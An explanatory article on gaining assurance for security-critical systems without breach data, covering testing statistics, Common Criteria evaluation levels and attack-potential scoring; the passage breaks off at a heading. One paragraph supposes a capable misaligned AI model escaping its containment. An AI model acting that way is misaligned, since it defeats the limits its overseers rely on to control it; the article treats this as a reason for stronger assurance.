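# Assuring systems against adversaries without breach data: Common Criteria, high-assurance certification and nuclear weapons surety

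## How can a system be trusted against attackers when no breaches have been recorded?

Some systems must withstand intelligent attackers from their first day in service. Examples include bank card chips, military computers that keep secret files from uncleared users and, at the extreme, nuclear weapons. Their owners want assurance, which in security engineering means grounds for confidence that a system meets its security claims. Assurance is distinct from the protections themselves, such as locks, passwords and guards. Most engineers get this confidence largely from experience. A brake manufacturer, for example, can estimate how often the next batch will fail because enough earlier brakes have failed. For systems under attack, the equivalent is breach data, meaning records of successful attacks from which someone could estimate a failure rate. These records are often sparse or missing, and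 nobody wants to collect them for nuclear weapons.

Governments have nevertheless built regimes for approving such systems, and three of these have long records. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, licensed laboratories examine security products at seven levels of increasing depth. A much smaller group of computer systems, most of them built for governments, has gone through far stricter certification than usual. The United States also runs a programme to keep its nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control, which it calls surety. The programme includes use control, which is meant to stop someone with access to a weapon from detonating it without authority, and a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present, each able to detect a wrong act by the other.

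### Accidents and attacks

Schneier's *Why Computers Are Insecure* distinguishes safety engineering, which has to cope with random faults, from security engineering, which has to cope with an adversary who causes faults at the worst possible moment. Corrosion weakens a bridge wherever water collects, but a saboteur looks for the one bolt whose loss would bring the bridge down, and looks for another if the owner welds that bolt in place. Because corrosion does not respond to the defence, last year's accidents are a fair guide to next year's. Past attacks are a weaker guide, because an attacker's chances depend on what the attacker has learned since and on what the defender did last.

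### How far clean testing goes

Even for accidents, where the statistics do work, it takes a great many tests to show that failures are very rare. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, but the trials alone support no stronger claim. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, which works for more than about 30 cases, to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a disaster can exclude a disaster rate above one in a hundred.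 Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

Critical software often has to meet far stricter figures than that. The most familiar, from civil aviation, is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

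*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to demonstrate by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

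Testers could try to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. According to the trend line for one program from an earlier experiment, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take some 340,000 years.

A more popular idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote on the output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli cite, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. When several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Testing can't rule out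 such failures at the low rates that matter. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours but share a flaw that appears once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably miss the flaw, and an engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini modelled the beliefs of an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. For that observer, the probability that the program will survive a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer would give a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure even odds of running for another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of surviving a billion more.

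An observer with strong prior confidence would need less evidence, so they asked what could justify such confidence. A development method's track record gives little. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes in a row still leave one chance in ten that the ninth project fails. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and even a correct proof covers only a formal description of the product, which may not match the actual product. Combining all of this evidence increases confidence, but by far less than the several orders of magnitude required.

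Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but those tests raise doubts about whether the test rig and the check on its answers can be trusted. They also disowned the fixed limits that readers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit varies with the system and the evidence. They were plainly unhappy that by 2011 people were citing their work to defend aviation's software guidance. The guidance had given up on stating error rates, since no method gave figures anyone could trust, and asked for good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini had called that an insufficient substitute in 1993.

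### Why the bound does not carry over

This arithmetic assumes that test inputs are drawn in the same way as inputs in real use. A device might accept 64-bit commands, one of which switches off its protection because of an oversight. A tester who sends three million of the roughly 18 billion billion possible commands at random will almost certainly see nothing wrong. The resulting bound of one failure in a million is correct for random commands, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who finds the dangerous command by reading the code and needs to send it only once.

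In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted to measure security the way engineers measure reliability, but they identified important differences between the two. A reliability engineer can in principle list every input and give each a probability. Attackers abandon methods that fail, learn from each other, and invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, so the probabilities keep changing. Hours of service are also a poor measure, since a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues proposed using the attacker's effort instead, measured in money, time, skill, and practice on another machine that the owner will never see. A record of failed attacks can also mislead, because each failure may bring a breach closer. Someone who has wrongly guessed half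 of the possible passwords has learned something that she could sell to another attacker, while the owner's log shows only a long run of successful defence.

They did not rule out using probability here. An ingenious attack and a freak natural event look much alike to the owner, because both are inputs he had not thought of. They left the question of how much the difference matters to empirical work. Whether anyone can put a useful number on a deliberate attack is still in dispute.

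Attackers also need far less labour than defenders. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), supposed a large product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A government defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 and 10%, which does not follow from his assumptions; the corrected figures make his case stronger.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers, whose combined effort is still a small fraction of the defender's. The model is crude and assumes a great many rare bugs, but that was a reasonable guess for big commercial software in 2001.

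### What a clean record is worth

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why years without a known breach should reassure us less than they do. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the bad event may not have happened yet. He mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which could mean that the password was good enough but could equally mean that no one had tried to guess it.

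The owner of a system with no recorded breaches usually cannot tell whether its defences are strong, few attackers have thought it worth attacking, or attacks have succeeded undetected. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and as Littlewood and colleagues observe, the owner may not see every breach. Some attackers also have strong reasons to keep quiet. Anderson describes an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows. Reporting the flaw would protect the agency's own citizens, while keeping it secret lets the agency spy on other countries' citizens, and the agency gets credit only for the spying.

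Researchers who wanted better data have had to produce their own. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment by Erland Jonsson and a colleague at Chalmers University in Sweden. Because real intrusion records were not available, they had students try to break into a system and timed them. The times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours. This result applies to those students and that system, and is little evidence of how a patient professional would perform.

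People who work on AI are interested in these regimes because they face the same gap in the evidence. A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Containment means technical and organisational limits on what a model can reach or do, which should hold even if the model is misaligned. Computer security has long had a similar idea. Irvine's *Security: Where Testing Fails* describes "confinement domains" that limit the damage malicious software can do, and requires that the mechanism enforcing them resist penetration and contain nothing malicious itself. The possible harm from a single failure is new. Reliability engineers learn by letting things fail, repairing them and starting again, but if a very capable misaligned model broke out of its containment, it might leave nobody able to make repairs. Incidents with weaker models would not establish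 the failure rate for a stronger one either, since it may find attacks that the weaker ones could not.

### What stands in for a failure rate

The three regimes differ greatly in detail, but they rely on the same five substitutes for breach data: a stated threat, review of the design, attempted attack by independent experts, control of people and process, and an authority that accepts the remaining risk. None of these yields a failure rate, so Littlewood and Strigini's complaint about aviation applies here too. Anyone who defends the substitutes has to argue that they catch things that counting breaches would miss.

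People can check whether a system is secure against a stated threat. The owner writes down which attackers the system must resist and what resources those attackers have. In Herley's terms, nobody can observe that a system is safe from all harm, but an examiner can observe whether it meets a list of goals. Attackers can still try something outside the list, and one such attack that succeeds refutes the claim that the goals were enough.

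Reviewers who did not build the system then study its design. A careful reader might well spot the fatal 64-bit command that three million random trials had missed. Review works best when there is little to read, and Anderson saw one way around the problem his arithmetic had shown, which was to make the security-critical part small enough for the defenders to find all its bugs. He doubted that commercial vendors would do this, because strict security makes work harder for the developers who write applications for their platforms, and the vendors need those developers.

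In a penetration test, experts attack the system with the owner's permission. This comes closest to a real attack, and if the testers get in, the owner knows the system can be breached. If they fail, the owner learns less, because different testers find different bugs and the next team may get in. The owner can still learn roughly how much time and skill an attack would take, which Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure instead of hours of operation.

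An attacker can bribe an operator or plant a flaw during design without touching the finished machine, so the regimes also govern who may work on a system, who watches them, and how parts and code are delivered. These rules are the main defence against insiders, adversaries who already have legitimate access.

Some doubt always remains, and somebody has to accept it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that when the evidence cannot show that a system meets its requirement, the decision to go ahead is a social and political one about acceptable risk, and engineers should not overstate the evidence to hide this. Formal approval adds no evidence, but it establishes who is responsible for the result. This matters because, as Anderson argues, trouble is likely when those able to protect a system would not suffer from its failure. One of his examples is the Common Criteria, under which the vendor pays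 a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. Under the Orange Book, the earlier American scheme, the party relying on the product evaluated it.

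## What do the Common Criteria levels certify?

A Common Criteria certificate means that a laboratory has checked a product against its vendor's written claims, and that a national body has accepted the laboratory's work. The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe only how deeply the laboratory looked. The claims are in a separate document, and a buyer who knows the level but has not read the claims knows rather little about the product.

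### From security target to certificate

A company that wants to sell a file server to a ministry first defines the target of evaluation, which is all or part of the product, with a set boundary and configuration. The Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 1* (2022) allows a vendor to submit a single co-processor on a chip, as long as nobody presents this as an evaluation of the whole product. Anything outside the boundary belongs to the operational environment, which the laboratory does not examine. If the company has bought in a component and cannot get the evidence an evaluator would need, that component also goes into the environment, and the evaluator assumes it works as intended.

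The company then writes a security target, which states the threats, assumptions and security claims that the laboratory will judge the product against. A threat consists of an attacker, an asset and a harmful action. For example, someone might pay a skilled hacker to copy confidential files from a company network. The company divides the work of countering each threat between the server and its environment, and must show that it has covered every threat. It could, for instance, make the server responsible for stopping eavesdroppers from reading files sent to a user.

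Next the company translates the server's share of the work into functional requirements, which describe what the product does. It takes them from a catalogue of standard sentences with blanks to fill in. In the entry on failed logins, the company fills in how many attempts it will allow, say three, and what the server will do after that. The standard wording lets a buyer compare two security targets even if their authors think about security in different terms.

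Assurance requirements come from a second catalogue and describe how to check that the functions work. They cover the documents the vendor must hand over, the tests it must run, the protection of its development site, and the laboratory's attempts to break in. A vendor can therefore have a product with few security functions examined very thoroughly, or one with many examined only lightly. Each EAL contains only assurance requirements, so two EAL4 products may have no security function in common.

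The company now hires an accredited laboratory. Its evaluators first check that the security target is complete and consistent. They do not ask whether the company picked the right threats, because the standard treats the statement of the problem as an axiom and leaves its origin out of scope. They then examine the server as the assurance requirements prescribe. The server passes if it meets its functional requirements with the specified level of assurance, and fails otherwise.

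A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. This review matters because many of the criteria call for expert judgement and the standard sets no requirements for the competence of evaluators. The national schemes are therefore largely responsible for making sure that a pass from one laboratory means roughly the same as a pass from another. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* page explains that a certificate must come with a certification report and the security target, so anyone can read what the laboratory examined. The agency recommends certified products to buyers, but its *Common Criteria* guidance also states that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

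### What the evaluators take for granted

The most important lines in a security target are often its assumptions about the environment. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true, and Part 1 on the Common Criteria Portal states that "they are not tested in any way". Its examples include assumptions that users will not write down their passwords and that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. A vendor may also require the environment to ensure that administrators do not behave maliciously. The buyer can write penalties into the administrators' contracts, but no evaluator checks whether this works, so the evaluation does not cover a corrupt administrator, who is an especially dangerous insider.

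A vendor may make assumptions only about the product's environment, not the product itself, and evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for that type of product. The buyer is supposed to check that the threats in the security target match its own, that its premises and staff fit the assumptions, and that it installs and runs the product according to the evaluated instructions. If any of these checks fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance.

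The standard also assumes that people will find new flaws once a certified product is in use. The vendor can then correct the product or rewrite the security target so that the flaw falls outside its scope. Either change may invalidate the old result, so the vendor needs a re-evaluation to keep the assurance.

Buyers can regain some control over the claims with a protection profile, which sets out the threats and requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, before any vendor submits one for evaluation. A vendor then writes a security target that conforms to the profile. Some profiles demand exact conformance, which prevents vendors from adding their own claims, so every product evaluated against the profile has passed much the same evaluation. International communities write the arrangement's collaborative protection profiles. These communities include vendors, test laboratories,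 governments and academics, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* page, so vendors have a say in what their own products are evaluated against.

### The seven levels

The table below condenses the EALs from the Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 5* (2022). "Semi-formal" refers to a notation with restricted syntax and defined meanings, and "formal" to one with a mathematical basis. The implementation is the source code or, for hardware, the equivalent drawings. The last column gives attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs, followed in brackets by the grade of vulnerability analysis, from 1 to 5.

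| Level and name | Design evidence | Access to the implementation | Testing | Attacker resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of interfaces, user guidance | None | Laboratory tests the product against its specification | No strength named; search for publicly known weaknesses (1) |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Adds a basic design and a description of the security architecture | None | Vendor tests; laboratory repeats a sample and adds its own tests | Basic (2) |
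| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Adds an architectural design | None | Vendor's tests cover the security functions more completely | Basic (2) |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete description of interfaces, design broken down into modules | Vendor supplies it for all security functions; laboratory studies a subset | As EAL3 | Enhanced-Basic (3) |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal descriptions, well-structured internals | Vendor supplies it for all security functions | Vendor's tests reach individual modules | Moderate (4) |
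| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal model of security policy; design must be layered and simple | Vendor maps all of it to the design | Stricter analysis of what the tests cover | High (5) |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design | As EAL6 | Vendor's tests reach the implementation; laboratory confirms all of them | High (5) |

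A laboratory can do an EAL1 evaluation without the vendor's help. From EAL2 upwards the vendor has to cooperate, though the work for EAL2 should not exceed good commercial practice. EAL4 is the first level at which anyone outside the company looks at the source code, and many commercial vendors stop there. Part 5 of the Common Criteria describes it as the highest level likely to be economically feasible "to retrofit to an existing product line". A company that wants EAL5 has probably planned for it from the start, because it is hard to give a large program well-structured internals once it is written.

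Some adjacent levels assume the same attacker, Basic at EAL2 and EAL3 and High at EAL6 and EAL7. EAL7 adds formal descriptions and more complete testing, which give the buyer better evidence of resistance to an attacker that an EAL6 product should already resist.

EAL7 is practical only for products with "tightly focused" security functions that people can analyse formally. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* list of June 2024 includes two EAL7 data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction between networks. A diode's specification can be short because it has only one security function, unlike a general-purpose operating system, which has many that interact.

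### Why a higher level need not mean a safer product

If one laboratory examines a server at EAL2 and another examines an identical server at EAL5, the two servers are equally hard to break into, but the owner of the second has better grounds for believing that it meets the claims made for it.

The Common Criteria Portal lists a data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT, versions FFHDD3_1 and FFHDD3_10, which the Singapore scheme certified at EAL4+ in March 2020. The Dutch scheme certified versions with the same numbers at EAL7+ in September 2023. The three-level increase does not necessarily mean that the diode had become harder to defeat.

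A product's level can also fall from one build to the next. The Spanish scheme certified a build of Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 database at EAL4+ in September 2023 and a later build at EAL2+ in May 2024. The lower level shows that the second evaluation was shallower, but it does not show that the later build was less secure.

The plus sign in a level such as EAL4+ means that the vendor has added requirements from outside the package or replaced some with stricter ones, and the additions vary widely. For Fortinet's firewall software, which the Dutch scheme certified at EAL4+ in August 2023, the listed addition is a procedure for handling flaws that people report after release. The Fox-IT diode's Singapore certificate also says EAL4+, but its addition is grade 5 vulnerability analysis, so the laboratory tested the diode against the same High attacker as an EAL7 laboratory would.

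Deeper examination sometimes improves a product. Evaluators find mistakes that the vendor then corrects, and the levels from EAL5 up require the vendor to build something that people can analyse. A company that simplifies its design to reach EAL6 has probably removed some flaws. But this benefit applies only to the functions inside the boundary and under the conditions in the security target, and a vendor can reach a high level more easily by claiming less.

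### Windows on a network of friends

Microsoft's certificates for Windows show how much an assumption can exclude. In October 2002 the US scheme certified Windows 2000 at EAL4, plus a procedure for handling flaws, and Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 received the same rating in 2005. The examination of this very large program was serious, and the rating was the best a vendor could expect for a product it had already built.

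Microsoft had based the security target for Windows 2000 on the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency published in 1999 for ordinary multi-user operating systems. The profile applies to a networked computer only if the whole network is under the same management and every system the computer communicates with follows the same security policy. The agency intended the profile for well-run organisations whose users are not hostile, to stop careless or casual attempts to get around the controls. It explicitly excluded determined, well-funded attackers.

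An office whose staff browsed the web or received outside email was exchanging data with strangers' computers, so it did not meet the assumption. A large share of Windows users in 2002 were in this position. They could have found the assumption in a public document, but "EAL4+" was much easier to advertise. The rating was correct for an isolated network but gave these users no assurance against an attacker on the internet.

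### Where the levels came from

The Common Criteria combine three earlier sets of rules. The US Orange Book of 1983 defined classes that tied assurance to particular functions, most of them for guarding military secrets, so it did not suit products that did something else. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom rated functions and assurance separately in their joint criteria of 1991, known as ITSEC. Canada had its own criteria. The governments merged all three into the first version of the Common Criteria in 1996, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the result as a standard in 1999. The merged criteria kept the European separation, so they could be used for almost any product, but a product could also receive a high assurance level while claiming only modest security functions.

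### Who recognises a certificate in 2026

A vendor can have a product certified once and sell it in many countries, which is the main commercial attraction. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement of May 2000 originally covered levels up to EAL4. A narrower arrangement replaced it in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority. Members now recognise each other's certificates up to EAL2, plus the procedure for handling flaws, or up to EAL4 if the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile. Any other certificate at EAL3 or above counts as EAL2. For example, if the French scheme certifies a smart card chip at EAL6+, another member's government has to accept it under the arrangement only as an EAL2 product. Certificates stay on the active list for five years unless the vendor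 obtains an extension.

In May 2026 the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had 18 countries that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). The programme for the annual conference in Rome included ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)* on 29 September, so the total may have grown since.

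Growth in membership does not show that governments find the evaluations more useful. The United Kingdom, which helped to write the ITSEC, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained in the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* that good security also depends on designing the surrounding system well, knowing what is happening in it, and responding quickly to threats. It thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to this, and it had seen little demand from British buyers and developers. The UK still accepts other countries' certificates.

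The United States still runs its Common Criteria scheme but has largely stopped using the levels. Since the early 2010s it has evaluated commercial products only against protection profiles it has approved, and products must conform to them exactly. The aim was to replace long evaluations, whose results depended on the laboratory, with specific tests that any competent laboratory could repeat. These profiles usually require little design evidence. A June 2026 US certificate for a Juniper network switch appears at EAL1 in sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database and is valid for two years.

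This EAL1 is more demanding than plain EAL1, the weakest examination in the table, because a profile adds detailed tests for its type of product, such as how a network device should set up an encrypted connection. Two competing switches that pass the same tests are also far easier to compare than two whose makers chose their own claims. But the assurance requirements at this level do not call for any outsider to read the source code, and the vulnerability analysis starts from weaknesses that are already public. The US approach is good at showing that a product does a standard list of things correctly, but it provides less assurance than EAL4 did for a buyer who expects new kinds of attack.

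### The move to CC:2022

The seven levels in the table come from CC:2022, the first major revision of the standard since 2017. The move from the previous version, 3.1, is nearly complete for new products. CCRA's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) let vendors start most new evaluations under 3.1 until 30 June 2024, and evaluations against profiles with exact conformance until 31 December 2025. National bodies may make rare exceptions, and a vendor can still start re-evaluating an old product under 3.1 within two years of its first certificate. A security target written under CC:2022 may conform to a 3.1 profile until the end of 2027.

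Members of the arrangement treat an EAL under one version as equivalent to the same EAL under the other, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Publications* page, so a vendor can build a new product on a component that has an older certificate. The match is not exact at EAL6 and EAL7. ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), a guidance note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that the formal model required at these levels now has to cover all of the product's security functions. The summaries of both levels in Part 5 still refer to a model of "select" policies. A new EAL6 certificate may therefore involve considerably more formal modelling than an old one, or than the summary of the level suggests.

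CC:2022 is also unlikely to stay current for long. Evaluators must apply a growing list of corrections, which will also be used in the next revision (Common Criteria Portal, 2025). The agenda for the users' forum (CCUF) meeting in Rome on 28 September 2026 included a session on changes in a new publication of the criteria.

### The European scheme

The European Union still uses the Common Criteria, but under a new scheme called EUCC, which has operated since February 2025 and is replacing member states' national schemes. The Dutch scheme, for example, stopped taking applications by 27 February 2025 and could issue certificates for one more year, according to TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*.

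EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", based on the grade of vulnerability analysis in the last column of the table. Grades 1 and 2 count as substantial, and grades 3 to 5 as high. The regulation, in the copy hosted by Glama, ties these grades to the work done to determine how well a product resists attempts to exploit its weaknesses in its operational environment. This is closer to what most buyers want to know than the amount of paperwork behind the design. Using these grades also removes some of the oddities of the EALs. For example, the Fox-IT diode would be "high" under either of its certificates, since both include grade 5.

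The new labels are coarse, though. "High" covers attackers from Enhanced-Basic to High, so a buyer who needs protection from the strongest attackers still has to look up the grade. The assumptions about the environment work as they did before, and a product with an unrealistic security target could in principle do well under either system. The old labels are also still in use. In May and June 2026, the French scheme issued EUCC certificates for software of the kind used in passports and electronic signatures, and the sec-certs database still lists them as EAL4+ and EAL5+.

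## How do evaluators judge how strong an attacker a product can resist?

When a vendor picks a grade of vulnerability analysis for its security target, it also claims that the product can resist attackers of a certain strength. To check the claim, evaluators search for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and score the effort each successful attack takes. They follow rules in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022), which labels the five grades AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

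### From a search to a test

Evaluators begin by searching public sources, such as mailing lists, security forums and research papers, for weaknesses reported in the product or in similar ones. They can drop a weakness if the product's environment would prevent attackers from exploiting it. For instance, if only authorised staff can get near a server, evaluators need not pursue a way of tampering with its case. They take that restriction from the security target, so an unrealistic assumption there can exclude an attack before anyone tries it.

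From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the evaluators also study the vendor's design documents and look for flaws the product might have. They consider whether an attacker could bypass a protection, tamper with it, or attack it directly, for example by guessing passwords. They also consider whether an attacker could learn secrets by monitoring the product in normal use, and whether the instructions could lead the owner to set it up insecurely. The documents include the vendor's account of how the protections defend themselves, and the evaluators design tests to disprove it.

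The evaluators rank these suspected flaws by how likely each is to exist, how much effort an attack would take, and how much control it would give the attacker. They use the ranking to plan the penetration tests, and they write up each test in enough detail for a colleague to repeat it. If a test shows that a suspected flaw does not exist, they have to find out why they expected it, because the vendor's documents may be wrong.

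### What each grade adds

AVA_VAN.1 is a survey in which evaluators look for easily identified weaknesses using the product, its security target, the user guidance and public information. EAL1 includes this grade, and its summary doesn't specify an attacker, but under the CEM the product must resist an attacker with Basic potential to pass.

AVA_VAN.2 has the same pass mark, but evaluators have more to search because the vendor now supplies a description of the interfaces, the design and the security architecture. They think through the general types of attack and draw on what they know about similar products, without following a fixed plan. The CEM does not expect them to know conference papers or university theses until AVA_VAN.3.

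At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluators also get part of the source code, and they follow up "areas of concern", such as an interface so needlessly complicated that it could well hide a mistake, although nobody has found one yet. If the vendor keeps the code secret, they may consult it only to follow up a concern, but if it is public, they should search it as an attacker would.

At AVA_VAN.4, evaluators must plan the analysis in advance. They specify what evidence they will consider, what they will look for in it and what kinds of flaw they will hypothesise, and they must use all the design evidence the vendor has supplied. AVA_VAN.5 requires the same kind of planned analysis against a stronger attacker. Someone else can check the plan for gaps, whereas an unplanned search depends a good deal on what an evaluator happens to find suspicious. At every grade, though, evaluators find some weaknesses only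 because they remember a similar product, and the CEM acknowledges that this method is not reproducible.

### Scoring an attack

Evaluators add up points for five factors of an attack that works. Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise is the attacker's general skill, while knowledge is information about the particular product, from public documents to details that only a few of the vendor's staff know. The window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs. It is "easy" if the attacker needs access for less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and "difficult" if the attacker needs access for at least a month or at least a hundred copies. Equipment ranges from software that anyone can download to specially built machines.

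| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
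| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

One factor can often replace another. For example, better equipment may save time. Evaluators then score the combination with the lower total. They can also rule an attack out entirely. If a key changes every week and extracting it takes two weeks, the window of opportunity is "none" and the points for the other factors do not matter.

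The total determines the attack potential needed to carry out the attack. A product fails every grade that requires it to resist an attacker with that potential.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Grades the product still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

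Suppose the easiest attack that works on a product takes two weeks (2 points), an expert (6), sensitive knowledge (7), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 23, so the attack requires High attack potential. The product passes AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 but fails AVA_VAN.5.

Now suppose the vendor has published the design. Knowledge scores 0, the total drops to 16, and an attacker with Moderate potential can succeed. The product passes AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 and fails the other two grades. The same product reached AVA_VAN.4 in the first case only because the vendor's staff kept the design secret. If the design leaked after certification, the attack would become easier, but the certificate would not change.

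### Weaknesses that stay in the product

A product can pass with known weaknesses. If the vendor of the 23-point product had asked for AVA_VAN.4, the evaluators would have passed it and listed the attack in their technical report as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that they judge only an attacker stronger than the one assumed could exploit. At AVA_VAN.5, any remaining weakness should require an attacker beyond High. At AVA_VAN.2, weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit may remain.

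Evaluators do not have to look for residual vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit. They also do not have to test a weakness that their analysis places in this group. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, requires them to report only residual vulnerabilities one step above the grade being evaluated. An AVA_VAN.2 report, for example, must include those at Enhanced-Basic but can leave out those at Moderate or higher. CSEC's reason is that evaluators will typically not have recognised the harder ones as weaknesses. A short list of residual vulnerabilities is therefore poor evidence that the product has few.

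Under the same note, evaluators should also search for known weaknesses in components that come with the product but lie outside the target of evaluation, if the buyer cannot easily replace them. They should repeat the search of public databases if it is at least 30 days old when the evaluation ends.

### How far to trust the total

The CEM states that its point values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. The values are a convention among experts, and small differences in judgement can change the result. If the evaluators in the first example had thought the attack would take a month instead of two weeks, the total would have been 25 and the product would have passed AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table when a case falls near a boundary.

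Even the CEM's own worked example is open to argument. A user has chosen a four-digit code, and the rules against repeated digits and simple sequences leave 5,026 possibilities. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The CEM gives this attack 1 point, for a layman who needs a few days and has "easy" access. But easy access adds a point in the table, so the total should be 2. Easy access also means access for less than a day, which is shorter than the attack takes, so another evaluator could call the access moderate and arrive at 5. The product fails every grade with any of these scores, but a four-point difference could easily change the result in a closer case.

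The time an attack takes can add many points to its score. An attack that took a layman more than six months, with no other advantages, would score 19, the top of the Moderate band. One that took an expert as long would score 25. A product vulnerable to the expert's attack could pass AVA_VAN.5, although many organisations could afford to pay one expert for a year.

The table leaves out motivation, even though the CEM describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. The CEM gives two sensible reasons: except at the extremes, nobody can derive the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation, and the value of an asset depends on who is valuing it. The vendor should instead consider motivation earlier, when choosing the grade. A score of 23 therefore estimates how much effort an attack would take, but not whether anyone will attempt one. The score is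 a rough version of the effort measure that Littlewood and colleagues wanted.

Attacks that nobody thought of are a bigger problem, because they get no score. The evaluators' verdict depends on the easiest successful attack they found. A much easier one may exist, so any error from an incomplete search overstates the product's resistance. Outsiders have found serious flaws in certified products, such as ROCA in smart-card chips in 2017. Combinations of weaknesses cause a similar error. Each weakness may look hard to exploit on its own, but one can make another easier to exploit, and the CEM warns that the product may then deserve a lower rating than the separate scores suggest.

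### Getting laboratories to agree

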